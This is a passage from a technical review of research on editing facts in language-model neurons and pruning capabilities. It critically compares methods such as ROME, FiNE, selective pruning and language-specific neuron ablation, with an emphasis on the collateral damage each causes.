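| 3 | (1, 0) | $1.67\,\delta$ | $0.6\,\delta$ |

The single-neuron edit changes facts 2 and 3 more than the target, fact 1, because neuron 1 is more active for them. ROME does not change fact 2, even though facts 1 and 2 use the same two neurons. It still changes fact 3, and with three facts in two dimensions, at least one pair of keys must overlap. ROME is therefore closer to editing a direction than to editing a neuron. It avoids the damage that occurs when facts don't align with individual neurons, but not the damage that comes from having more facts than dimensions.

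### A stricter test of specificity

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that ROME's good specificity depended on the wording of the test. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2 Medium also completed a sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Rome" if the Louvre was mentioned earlier in the text. They built a harder version of CounterFact by adding the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt. They also tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and a constrained form of fine-tuning. The table gives the fraction of neighbouring prompts that kept the true answer.

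| Editor | GPT-2 XL, standard | GPT-2 XL, edit stated first | GPT-J, standard | GPT-J, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited models also did worse, perhaps because the added statement showed them the false answer, so the edited models' scores should be compared with those in the first row. By that comparison, ROME's shortfall on GPT-2 XL grew from 0.02 to 0.38. The standard test also measured only the old and new answers. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared the model's predictions over all words before and after the edit, the average divergence caused by ROME in GPT-2 XL was about 22 times as large when the prompt stated the edit first.

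The damage here probably comes mainly from the edit being too strong for its context, rather than from overlap between the keys of different facts. When a text mentions the Louvre, the edited key is present in full, so the layer writes the new value at that point, as intended. Attention can then carry that value to a later sentence about someone else. This could happen even if the Louvre shared no neurons with any other subject.

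### Interference between successive edits

Overlapping keys matter more when someone makes many edits to the same model. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula to a series of edits. After $n$ edits, the output for an unrelated fact $j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is the key of edit $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that this edit had to make to the output for its own fact. Each new edit disturbs the original facts and all earlier edits, so the first edits suffer most. The sum is certain to stay at zero only if every $p$ is zero. That requires the keys to be at right angles after whitening, a transformation that uses $C$ to remove the correlations between neurons.

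Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for all pairs among 128 subjects in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer had some overlapping pairs. Most values were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly there in bigger models, but a few were large. Without the whitening, the keys did not tend to be at right angles. Editing a single neuron involves no whitening, so it lacks this protection.

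Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and state that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Their measurements suggest slower growth for unrelated facts. The overlaps average about zero, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and the sum of independent contributions grows with the square root of their number. If a typical overlap were ±0.03, the disturbance would reach about a third of an edit's size after 100 edits and nearly a full edit's size after 1,000. Related edits could add up faster. Hu and colleagues also measure superposition by kurtosis, which describes the shape of the distribution of overlaps. The expected disturbance depends on the variance, and a few very large overlaps can make the kurtosis high even when the variance is small.

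Some of those large overlaps may have a cause other than a shortage of dimensions. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so editing one man's native language there would also change the other's. It was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the names also end alike. ROME takes the key from the last token of the name, and in the first layer that token's representation contains little information about the rest of the name. The key may therefore represent the ending "ovsky" or "1" instead of the person or the product. If so, the edit targets the wrong thing, much as ablating neurons for the word "bank" affects both of its senses.

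### Neurons for grammatical number

If knowledge neurons respond partly to words, the same procedure should find neurons for properties of language that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested this on BERT using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They searched across many combinations of determiner and noun. One neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) came up every time the determiner was "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, came up in 93% of cases with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither came up for determiners of the other grammatical number.

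Zeroing the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely before plural nouns, including words that weren't part of the search, such as "several" and "both". Most singular determiners became more likely. "Scattered" also became less likely. It isn't a plural word, since "scattered rioting" is good English, but it appears more often with plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, which only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

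Despite these shifts in probability, zeroing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong determiner. Editing a fact's knowledge neurons was also unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite tests by other researchers in which such edits produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. ROME succeeded far more often, but its effects were narrow. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

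Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge. The unreliable edits are weak evidence for this, since a fact spread over 50 neurons would also survive the loss of four. The narrow effects of ROME are better evidence, because someone who believed that Rome was the capital of Canada would also believe that Ottawa wasn't.

Their conclusion changes where we should expect collateral damage. If a neuron's function is to make "Dublin" more likely, editing it should harm other facts whose answer is Dublin, and sentences where Dublin is just a likely word. Facts about the Irish economy could be completely unaffected. The damage would come from one feature that many facts use, as with the bed unit in the image classifier.

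Probability shifts like these rarely change an answer, so tests that check only answers can miss damage. A narrow edit can also look specific because it failed to change things it should have. For example, an edit that affects "toothache" but not "tooth pain" is unlikely to harm facts about Canada.

### Optimised edits to about 20 neurons

Later work has made neuron edits much more effective. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, developed a method called FiNE, which selects neurons by how directly they promote the old answer. For each token of that answer, the score is

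$$c_i = h_i\,(u \cdot v_i) ,$$

where $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute that token's score at the output. A neuron scores highly if it is active at the end of the prompt and its output vector raises the token's score. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact in GPT-J, and excludes the last few layers. An optimiser then adjusts the output vectors of these neurons until the model gives the new answer, with penalties for changing other predictions and for repeating the new answer. The edit changes tens of thousands of parameters, while ROME changes tens of millions.

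Pan and colleagues measured specificity mainly by asking the model other questions about the same subject. After an edit changes the host city of the next Olympic Games, for example, the model should still correctly state how often the Games take place. The table gives the percentage of these answers that the edit left unchanged. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT, and the last row shows FiNE with random neurons instead of the selected ones.

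| Editor | Edit success, range over the three models | Unchanged, GPT-J | Unchanged, LLaMA-2 | Unchanged, LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 17.1–21.3 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 |
| ROME | 98.7–99.4 | 37.4 | 49.1 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 98.0–99.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 39.5 |
| PMET | 94.8–96.0 | 47.6 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| FiNE | 99.8–100 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
| FiNE, random neurons | 85.6–100 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.1 |

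The knowledge-neuron edits failed, and the models gave the new answer slightly less often than before. Pan and colleagues treat the specificity scores for these edits as invalid, because an edit that changes nothing would score 100%. But these edits scored only 74% to 83%, so they caused collateral damage to 17% to 26% of the other answers without making the new answer more frequent.

ROME did much worse here than on CounterFact because this test uses questions about other relations of the edited subject, whereas CounterFact tests the same relation on other subjects. ROME's key identifies the subject, so the new value can affect answers to any question about that subject. After an edit changed the actress Jean Smart's profession to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic.

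Even when Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the layer that ROME edits, 80.2% of other answers stayed the same, compared with 49.1% for ROME. Restricting FiNE to layer 25 instead raised this to 95.4%. Editing more neurons per token made the new fact carry over better to related questions but tended to disturb other answers slightly more. FiNE also made the models' output more repetitive, which these scores don't measure. It lowered fluency in GPT-J from 612 to 546, while ROME lowered it only to 600. Without the rule that protects the last layers, FiNE lowered it to 451.

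FiNE handled large numbers of edits better than ROME. ROME performed poorly at 100 edits to GPT-J and stopped working as the number rose, whereas FiNE still worked at 800, though less well than for a single edit. Pan and colleagues attribute this to FiNE's more precise localisation. They didn't compare FiNE with interventions on SAE features.

### Shared neurons or poor localisation

An edit can harm other facts because those facts share neurons with the target fact, or because the edit changes neurons that have little to do with the target. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps in editing it. They used causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to choose the middle layers for editing. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer produces the answer, then restores the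 original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J, trying nine layers for each. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. Tracing was no more helpful for choosing where to erase a fact, and the conclusion was the same when they measured success by the effect on neighbouring facts. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in others. Their experiments compared whole layers, so finding the right neurons within a layer may still matter.

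FiNE's control with random neurons gave a similar result. Editing random neurons succeeded in 98.9% of cases on LLaMA-2 and in all cases on LLaMA-3. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited neurons stored the fact. Choosing the neurons carefully mattered more for how well the new fact generalised. When Pan and colleagues asked about the subject under another name, the edited LLaMA-2 gave the new answer 89.8% of the time with selected neurons and 73.9% with random ones.

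None of these studies tested whether shared features caused the damage, for example by restoring the lost feature and checking whether the damage disappears. The comparison by Pan and colleagues still allows a rough estimate. ROME changed 51% to 63% of the other answers about the same subject, while FiNE with random neurons changed 11% to 16%. Selecting the neurons reduced the damage by another 3 to 6 points in the LLaMA models and not at all in GPT-J. Most of ROME's damage on this test therefore came from its editing method, particularly its use of a key that doesn't distinguish between relations. Shared neurons could account for at most the 7% to 16% of answers that FiNE still changed. The control can't narrow this range because random neurons also take part in many facts.

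The damage from knowledge-neuron edits in the larger models seems to result from a failure to localise the facts. An edit to a neuron shows that two facts share it only if the edit affects both, and these edits barely affected their targets. In BERT, the edits did affect their targets, and the overlap counts show that facts share knowledge neurons heavily. The erasure experiments in BERT are therefore the most likely to show damage from shared neurons, although Dai and colleagues report no random control for them.

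The tests on which FiNE scored well may also have left out the facts most likely to share the neurons it edits. To change the citizenship that GPT-J gives for the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, a state in Malaysia, FiNE selected neurons that promote words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". Editing these neurons could easily change the model's answers about the citizenship of other Indians, the kind of neighbouring fact that CounterFact tests. In the three datasets that Pan and colleagues used, at most 0.9% of the specificity questions were about a subject other than the one edited.

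## Pruning the neurons attributed to a capability

Changing a fact takes edits to a few neurons, but removing a whole capability, such as programming, can mean pruning thousands. Under superposition, pruning each neuron should also damage other features slightly, and this damage can add up over thousands of neurons.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, proposed a method called selective pruning. It needs a "forget" dataset, which represents the capability to remove, and a "retain" dataset, which represents what the model should keep. Each neuron gets the score

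$$\text{score} = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}}{I_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon} ,$$

where $I$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the highest-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating the scores allows for other neurons taking over the work of the removed ones. Measuring both capabilities after every step also makes it possible to compare models at equal damage to the target.

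The experiments covered four families of language models (OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa), the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and an image classifier. In the largest OPT model, pruning that lowered next-token accuracy on general text by 5% lowered it on code by about 35%. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, it had doubled on general text, so the loss rose six times as much on code.

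Among other pairs of capabilities, recognising birds separated well from recognising other objects, but Python was harder to separate from programming in general than code was from general text. One would expect this if Python shares features such as loops and function calls with other programming languages.

The largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text also varied by model. It was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B, 52.4 in Galactica-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout and Pythia without it, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout made the neurons more specialised. They had expected the opposite, because dropout encourages redundancy. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

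The scoring rule can hide collateral damage because it averages a neuron's activation over the whole retain set. The neuron from the first section has activation 4 on Python and 3 on romance. If the retain set is all text except Python, romance makes up about 5% of it, so the neuron's average there is only 0.16 and its score is 25. A second neuron, with activation 4 on Python and 0.2 on all other text, scores 20. The method therefore prunes the first neuron sooner, even though romance passages depend on it far more than any non-Python text depends on the second.

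Pochinkov and Schoots also tried alternatives, including the root mean square, which gives more weight to rare large activations. It would reverse the order, with scores of 5.8 and 20. They preferred the average absolute activation because it performed well most reliably, but they judged performance by average accuracy, which also gives rare topics little weight.

They also used the method to make LLaMA-2 7B less toxic, removing 0.5% of its MLP neurons and 0.5% of its attention units. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. Removing the same percentages again reduced the score to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000, much like the collapse described earlier from removing a handful of critical units.

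### Models specialised for mathematics or code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised for mathematics and two for code. They scored each neuron by

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma} ,$$

where the numerator is the difference between the neuron's average absolute activations on the model's own task and on other material, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all prompts. The other material consisted of everyday conversations and questions about short passages.

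Removing the highest-scoring 5% or so of neurons brought the models close to failure on their own task, and removing about 10% made them fail completely. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons, those most closely tied to the other material, did less harm. The table gives accuracy after these removals. Its last column gives the percentage of answers in which the larger mathematics model got stuck in a loop or failed to stop.

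| Lowest-scoring neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B | Loops, maths 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 | 99.7 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 | 99.6 |

Siam and colleagues describe this decline as gradual, but the smaller code model lost 15 points when they removed the lowest-scoring 5% of its neurons, which were supposed to matter least for code. Removing random neurons hurt performance more at every level, though this comparison used only two random draws.

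The last column shows severe damage that accuracy doesn't measure. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still answered 69% of problems correctly, but almost none of its answers ended normally. It often gave the right answer and then repeated symbols until it reached the length limit, which still counted as correct.

Siam and colleagues measured damage to other tasks only indirectly, by comparing the pruned and original models' outputs on 200 questions about passages and 200 conversation prompts, using automatic measures of similarity in meaning. The outputs stayed relatively similar after they removed the highest-scoring neurons, and changed most after they removed the lowest-scoring ones. This counts against the idea that the collapse in mathematics and code came from removing critical units, whose loss damages all text. But these measures can miss factual errors,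 because an answer that gives the wrong year can look very similar to one that gives the right year.

They also didn't test the mathematics models on code or the code models on mathematics. They had left each skill out of the other's comparison material because earlier work suggests that the two share underlying structure. These are the tasks where pruning shared neurons would be most likely to cause damage.

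### Where the damage falls across languages

Languages make a better test, because researchers can remove the neurons of one language and measure the loss on each of the others. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how often each neuron is active on text in each language. They divided each neuron's frequencies by their sum to get a distribution $p_k$ over languages, and calculated its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low if the neuron is active mostly on one or two languages. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were not often active on any language, and assigned each one to every language on which it was active often enough.

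The method selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron was assigned to 1.5 languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can therefore label a neuron as specific to a language even if other languages share it.

Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons of one language at a time and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, the model's answers to questions in six languages. The table shows how much lower each language's rating was than after zeroing random neurons, calculated from their published ratings. Bold marks the language whose neurons were zeroed.

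| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **1.72** | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | **1.72** | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | **1.34** | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | **0.79** | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | **1.58** | 0.19 |
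| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | **1.15** |

On average, the target language lost 1.38 points and each other language lost 0.62. Zeroing the Spanish neurons harmed French more than Spanish, and zeroing the Vietnamese neurons harmed French, Spanish and Indonesian slightly more than Vietnamese. In every row, the other five languages together lost more than the target. Small changes may be noise, since zeroing random neurons changed the ratings by up to 0.26 in either direction.

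Tang and colleagues nevertheless call the effect on other languages negligible, because perplexity rose mainly in the target language. Both results can be true, since experimenters measure perplexity by giving the model the correct text before each token, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. A model writing its own answer conditions on the tokens it has already written, so one error can lead to more.

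The damage to French is too large to be the small, evenly spread loss that superposition predicts for random features. The Spanish neurons make up about 0.27% of the model's neurons and no more than about 4% of any layer. If they carried only an average share of the features for French, zeroing them should barely have affected it, but its rating fell by 39% compared with the random control. French must depend heavily on these neurons, perhaps because one feature, such as a word ending common to both languages, serves both. Removing the bed unit in the image classifier harmed two classes for the same reason. Damage between unrelated languages, such as Vietnamese and French, is harder to explain this way, although these two share an alphabet.

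Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) published a full matrix of perplexities for BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model, in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*. They selected neurons that contribute unusually strongly to the similarity between the model's activations on different texts in the same language. The table summarises the effect of removing these neurons.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Rise in the target's perplexity | Rise in the other eight languages |
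|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 3–5% |
| Chinese | 6.3% | 47% | 4–7% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 1–2% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 17% | 1–6% |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | 27% | 1–3% |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 309% | 47–109% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 83% | 14–18% |
| Hindi | 4.5% | 220% | 6–12% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 3–6% |
| Random | 10% | – | 10–13% (all nine) |

Most of these sets are far more specific than Tang and colleagues' sets appear to be, judging by the GPT-4 ratings. Removing the Indonesian neurons multiplied perplexity on Indonesian by 16 and barely affected anything else. Removing the Vietnamese neurons harmed other languages only slightly more than removing a similar number of random neurons.

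The Arabic neurons are the exception. Removing them raised perplexity on every other language by 47% or more, while removing slightly more neurons at random raised it by at most 13%. Zeng and colleagues describe the effect on other languages as small and don't discuss this case. The model clearly uses the Arabic neurons for all nine languages, but the matrix can't show whether they carry many separate features or a few that every language depends on. The random control also removes too many neurons to be a fair comparison for the smaller sets, because removing 1.5% of neurons at random would do less harm than removing 10%.

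Newer studies suggest that writing systems account for some of the overlap between languages' neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) applied the entropy method to 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. Languages in other scripts, such as Chinese and Hindi, shared few neurons with languages in the Latin alphabet. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that some language neurons still respond to a text after its words are shuffled, and concluded that they reflect spelling and pieces of words more than grammar. In Gemma-2 2B, ablating these neurons raised perplexity on English, French and Chinese much more than ablating random ones. Removing "French neurons" may therefore partly mean removing neurons for accented letters.

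The entropy method also counts a neuron as active only when its value before gating is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found neurons that distinguish a language by negative values, or by a shift within the positive range. Its English neurons identified by positive values help the model produce English, while a separate group identified by negative values helps it switch from English to another language. Zeroing both groups would therefore interfere with two different functions. The neurons that both methods identified were the most selective.

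Not every study finds damage to other languages. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) separated neurons specific to one language from neurons that several languages share. Deactivating both kinds for one language harmed that language more than deactivating only the specific ones, but didn't significantly affect other languages. The paper's explanation is that the shared neurons are spread fairly evenly over many languages, so each loses only a few. Superposition predicts a similar pattern of many small losses. But the study measured whether the model gave the right number in the right language, and small losses may not change that.

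*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the entropy method to 11 programming languages and English, with mixed results. With a limit of 400 neurons, removal mostly affected the target language. In other settings, for some languages, the method found no neurons that mattered more to the target than to the rest. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had neurons that clearly mattered more to it than to the other languages. This agrees with the results of selective pruning, which also separated Python poorly from other code.

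### Concepts that return after pruning

Pruned capabilities can come back if the model is trained further. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then zeroed the top half. Their "neurons" appear to be coordinates of each layer's output, since the numbering fits 768 units in each of seven layers.

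In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, pruning reduced the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) for place names from 0.959 to 0.049. The score over all types of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034, so the model lost nearly all its ability to recognize names, not just places. Two further passes through the training data brought the overall score back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928.

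The model relearned place names in different units. The last layer's share of the most place-sensitive units fell from 22% to 9%, while a middle layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. One unit that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight passes it responded to both the old and new words. If relearning generally works this way, it increases the number of features per unit, and pruning the same concept a second time should do more collateral damage. Lo and colleagues didn't test a second pruning.

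The control casts doubt on whether the pruning targeted place names at all. In DistilGPT2, the only model with a random control, pruning the units ranked highest for places lowered the overall score from 0.434 to 0.385. Pruning the same number of random units lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, more than four times the loss. Lo and colleagues say they expected this, because random units probably don't encode coherent concepts that matter for the task, but that would be a reason to expect random pruning to do less damage.

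The position of the pruned units is a better explanation. Only about 1% of the units ranked highest for places were in the first of DistilGPT2's seven layers, whereas random pruning would take about 14% of its units from there. Damage to the first layer affects all later layers. A fair control would have removed the same number of random units from each layer as the targeted pruning did.

Recovery alone doesn't show that a concept had survived in other units. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned them again from scratch, though the speed of recovery suggests that much of the necessary information remained. After targeted pruning and eight passes of retraining, DistilGPT2 scored 0.507, higher than before pruning, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra training itself. Siam and colleagues also found that retraining restores much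 of what pruning removes. After the larger code model lost 35% of its neurons, retraining raised its score from 43% to 68%.

### Losses that averages hide

Research on model compression, in which engineers prune networks to reduce the computation they need, shows that average accuracy can hide concentrated damage. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers, looking for images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Comparing groups makes it less likely that a difference is due to chance in one training run. Networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but disagreed consistently on a small set of images. These images were often atypical or noisy, and the losses in accuracy fell disproportionately on rare kinds of example.

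Superposition could explain this, because rare features tend to share dimensions and have little capacity to lose. But unusual images are also harder to classify, so the network may already have been close to misclassifying them, and almost any disturbance could change its answer. Hooker and colleagues also pruned individual weights instead of whole neurons. Their results show that an average can hide such losses, but they don't show that shared neurons cause them.

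The average loss limits how bad the hidden damage can be. If accuracy over $K$ equally large classes falls by $\delta$ on average, and no class improves, then no class can have lost more than $K\delta$, a limit that weakens as $K$ grows. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the class "rocket" from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. That average would be the same if every class had lost 0.4 points or if one had lost about 40 and the rest nothing. With thousands of topics, as in a general text dataset, an equally small average loss could include the complete loss of some topics.

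The limit is also weaker than it looks if the model scored close to chance before pruning. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. LLaMA-2 7B scored only 8.6 points above that before the toxicity pruning, so its loss of 0.6 points was about 7% of its margin over guessing. The model could also have lost a good deal of other knowledge that it couldn't express on this test.

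Averages are better at ruling out heavy damage to everything than at ruling out sparse damage. When OPT lost 35% of its accuracy on code and 5% on general text, most ordinary text can't have suffered nearly as much as code. Testing for sparse damage requires separate scores for many narrow topics, but some topic will always look badly damaged by chance. One solution is to split each topic's test examples in half, use the first half to find the topics whose scores dropped most, and measure their drop on the second half. Real drops would remain in the second half, but those due to chance would mostly disappear. Repeating the measurement on the same topics after pruning random neurons would then show whether targeted pruning concentrates the damage more than ordinary pruning does. The random neurons would be matched to the targeted ones by layer and typical output, and their number adjusted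 until the average drop is equal.

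## Neurons against feature directions in erasing facts and attributes

If neurons are the wrong units to remove, removing feature directions should do less damage for the same effect on the target. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, the damage differed by a factor of 50. That calculation assumed the feature's direction was known, but in a real model researchers have to estimate it, and a bad estimate can cancel the advantage. Partly for this reason, direct comparisons of the two methods on facts give conflicting results.

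### Erasing private facts

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that features work much better than neurons for erasing facts. They invented 1,500 private facts about fictional people (phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses), wrote six queries for each, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B on them until the models learned the answers. They then tried to erase the facts by editing the down-projection matrix $W$ of the MLP layers in two ways.

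The neuron edit permanently zero-ablates knowledge neurons by setting their columns in $W$ to zero. These neurons were identified with a variant of Dai and colleagues' attribution method.

FeatureEdit starts with the SAE features most active on a fact, meaning those whose activation is at least 30% of the highest feature activation. It uses the SAE's weights to turn each feature into a vector with one entry per neuron, and finds the entries larger than 0.1 in absolute value. It then zeroes weights in $W$ at the corresponding positions. The table gives the approximate results.

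| Measure | Neuron edit | Feature edit |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on private queries, original wording | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Failures on private queries, other wordings | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Correct answers to unrelated queries | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The feature edit erased more private facts than the neuron edit and did less damage to unrelated ones, so it performed better even though the two edits didn't affect the target equally. A weaker neuron edit might have spared more unrelated facts, but it would presumably have erased even fewer private ones.

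The cause of the difference is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues edited the same matrices in both cases to make the comparison fair, but they don't report how many weights each edit changed, and their text and equation imply very different numbers. According to the text, FeatureEdit zeroes individual weights. A vector of length 1 has fewer than 100 entries above 0.1, so the edit would zero fewer than 100 weights per feature, while zeroing one neuron in the 2B model removes a column of 2,304 weights. But in the equation, FeatureEdit zeroes whole columns, which could remove up to 99 neurons per feature.

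If FeatureEdit zeroes individual weights, it may have done less damage partly because it was a much smaller edit, although it would then be surprising that it also erased more. If it zeroes columns, it is also a neuron ablation. The result would then show that an SAE can be better than attribution for choosing which neurons to remove, but it would provide little evidence about how editing neurons compares with editing directions.

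The published equations can't be exactly what the researchers ran. The equations use an SAE feature's index as the row index of the weight to zero, but the 2B model's SAE has 36,864 features per layer and the weight matrix has only 2,304 rows. The features also come from the residual stream after the MLP block, so their directions should have one entry per residual-stream coordinate, not one per neuron.

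Under either reading, FeatureEdit is not directional ablation. To stop a layer from writing along a residual-stream direction $d$ of length 1, one would replace $W$ with

$$W - d\,(d^\top W) ,$$

which changes most weights slightly and sets few of them to zero. Matching the number of changed weights would therefore not make such an edit comparable to a neuron edit. A better match would be how much each edit changes the layer's output on ordinary text.

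After the neuron edit, the models still answered about 75% of the reworded private queries correctly but only 20% of the unrelated ones, so they did better on the facts the edit was meant to erase than on those it should have spared. Perhaps the models already did badly on the unrelated queries, or fine-tuning on six wordings had made the private facts unusually hard to erase. Chen and colleagues don't report the score before editing, so we can't tell how far the edit lowered it to reach 20%. The 50-point gap between the two edits doesn't depend on that baseline.

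Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to features being more specific than neurons. They tested this by mixing facts from five relations with other facts in varying proportions. The features for the five relations became more active as the share of those facts rose and were almost inactive when there were none, whereas the neurons were clearly active even then. This supports the explanation, but the test favours features, because Chen and colleagues chose the features for being highly active on particular facts and the neurons for their effect on the answer, and because an SAE sets weak activations to exactly zero.

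### Changing one attribute of a city

Erasure is a crude test, because almost any damage can make a model fail to answer. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the model to give a particular new answer. Its dataset covers five types of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. An intervention has to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

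Suppose an experimenter wants Llama-2 7B to say that Paris is in Japan. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and save the residual-stream vector at the city's name. They then run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the part of the Paris vector that supposedly represents the country with the same part of the Tokyo vector. The model should now answer "Japan". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this task with the same example.

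The Cause score is the percentage of cases in which the target attribute takes its new value. The Iso score (for "isolate") is the percentage of cases in which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over the other attributes. If a swap changes the country to Japan but also changes the language and the time zone, Cause is 100% and Iso is 60%, because three of the five other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the mean of the two, here 80%.

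In general, the intervention replaces the Paris vector with

$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + P\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}) ,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part to be swapped. To swap individual coordinates, $P$ keeps some entries of the vector and sets the rest to zero. To swap directions, $P$ projects onto a set of learned directions.

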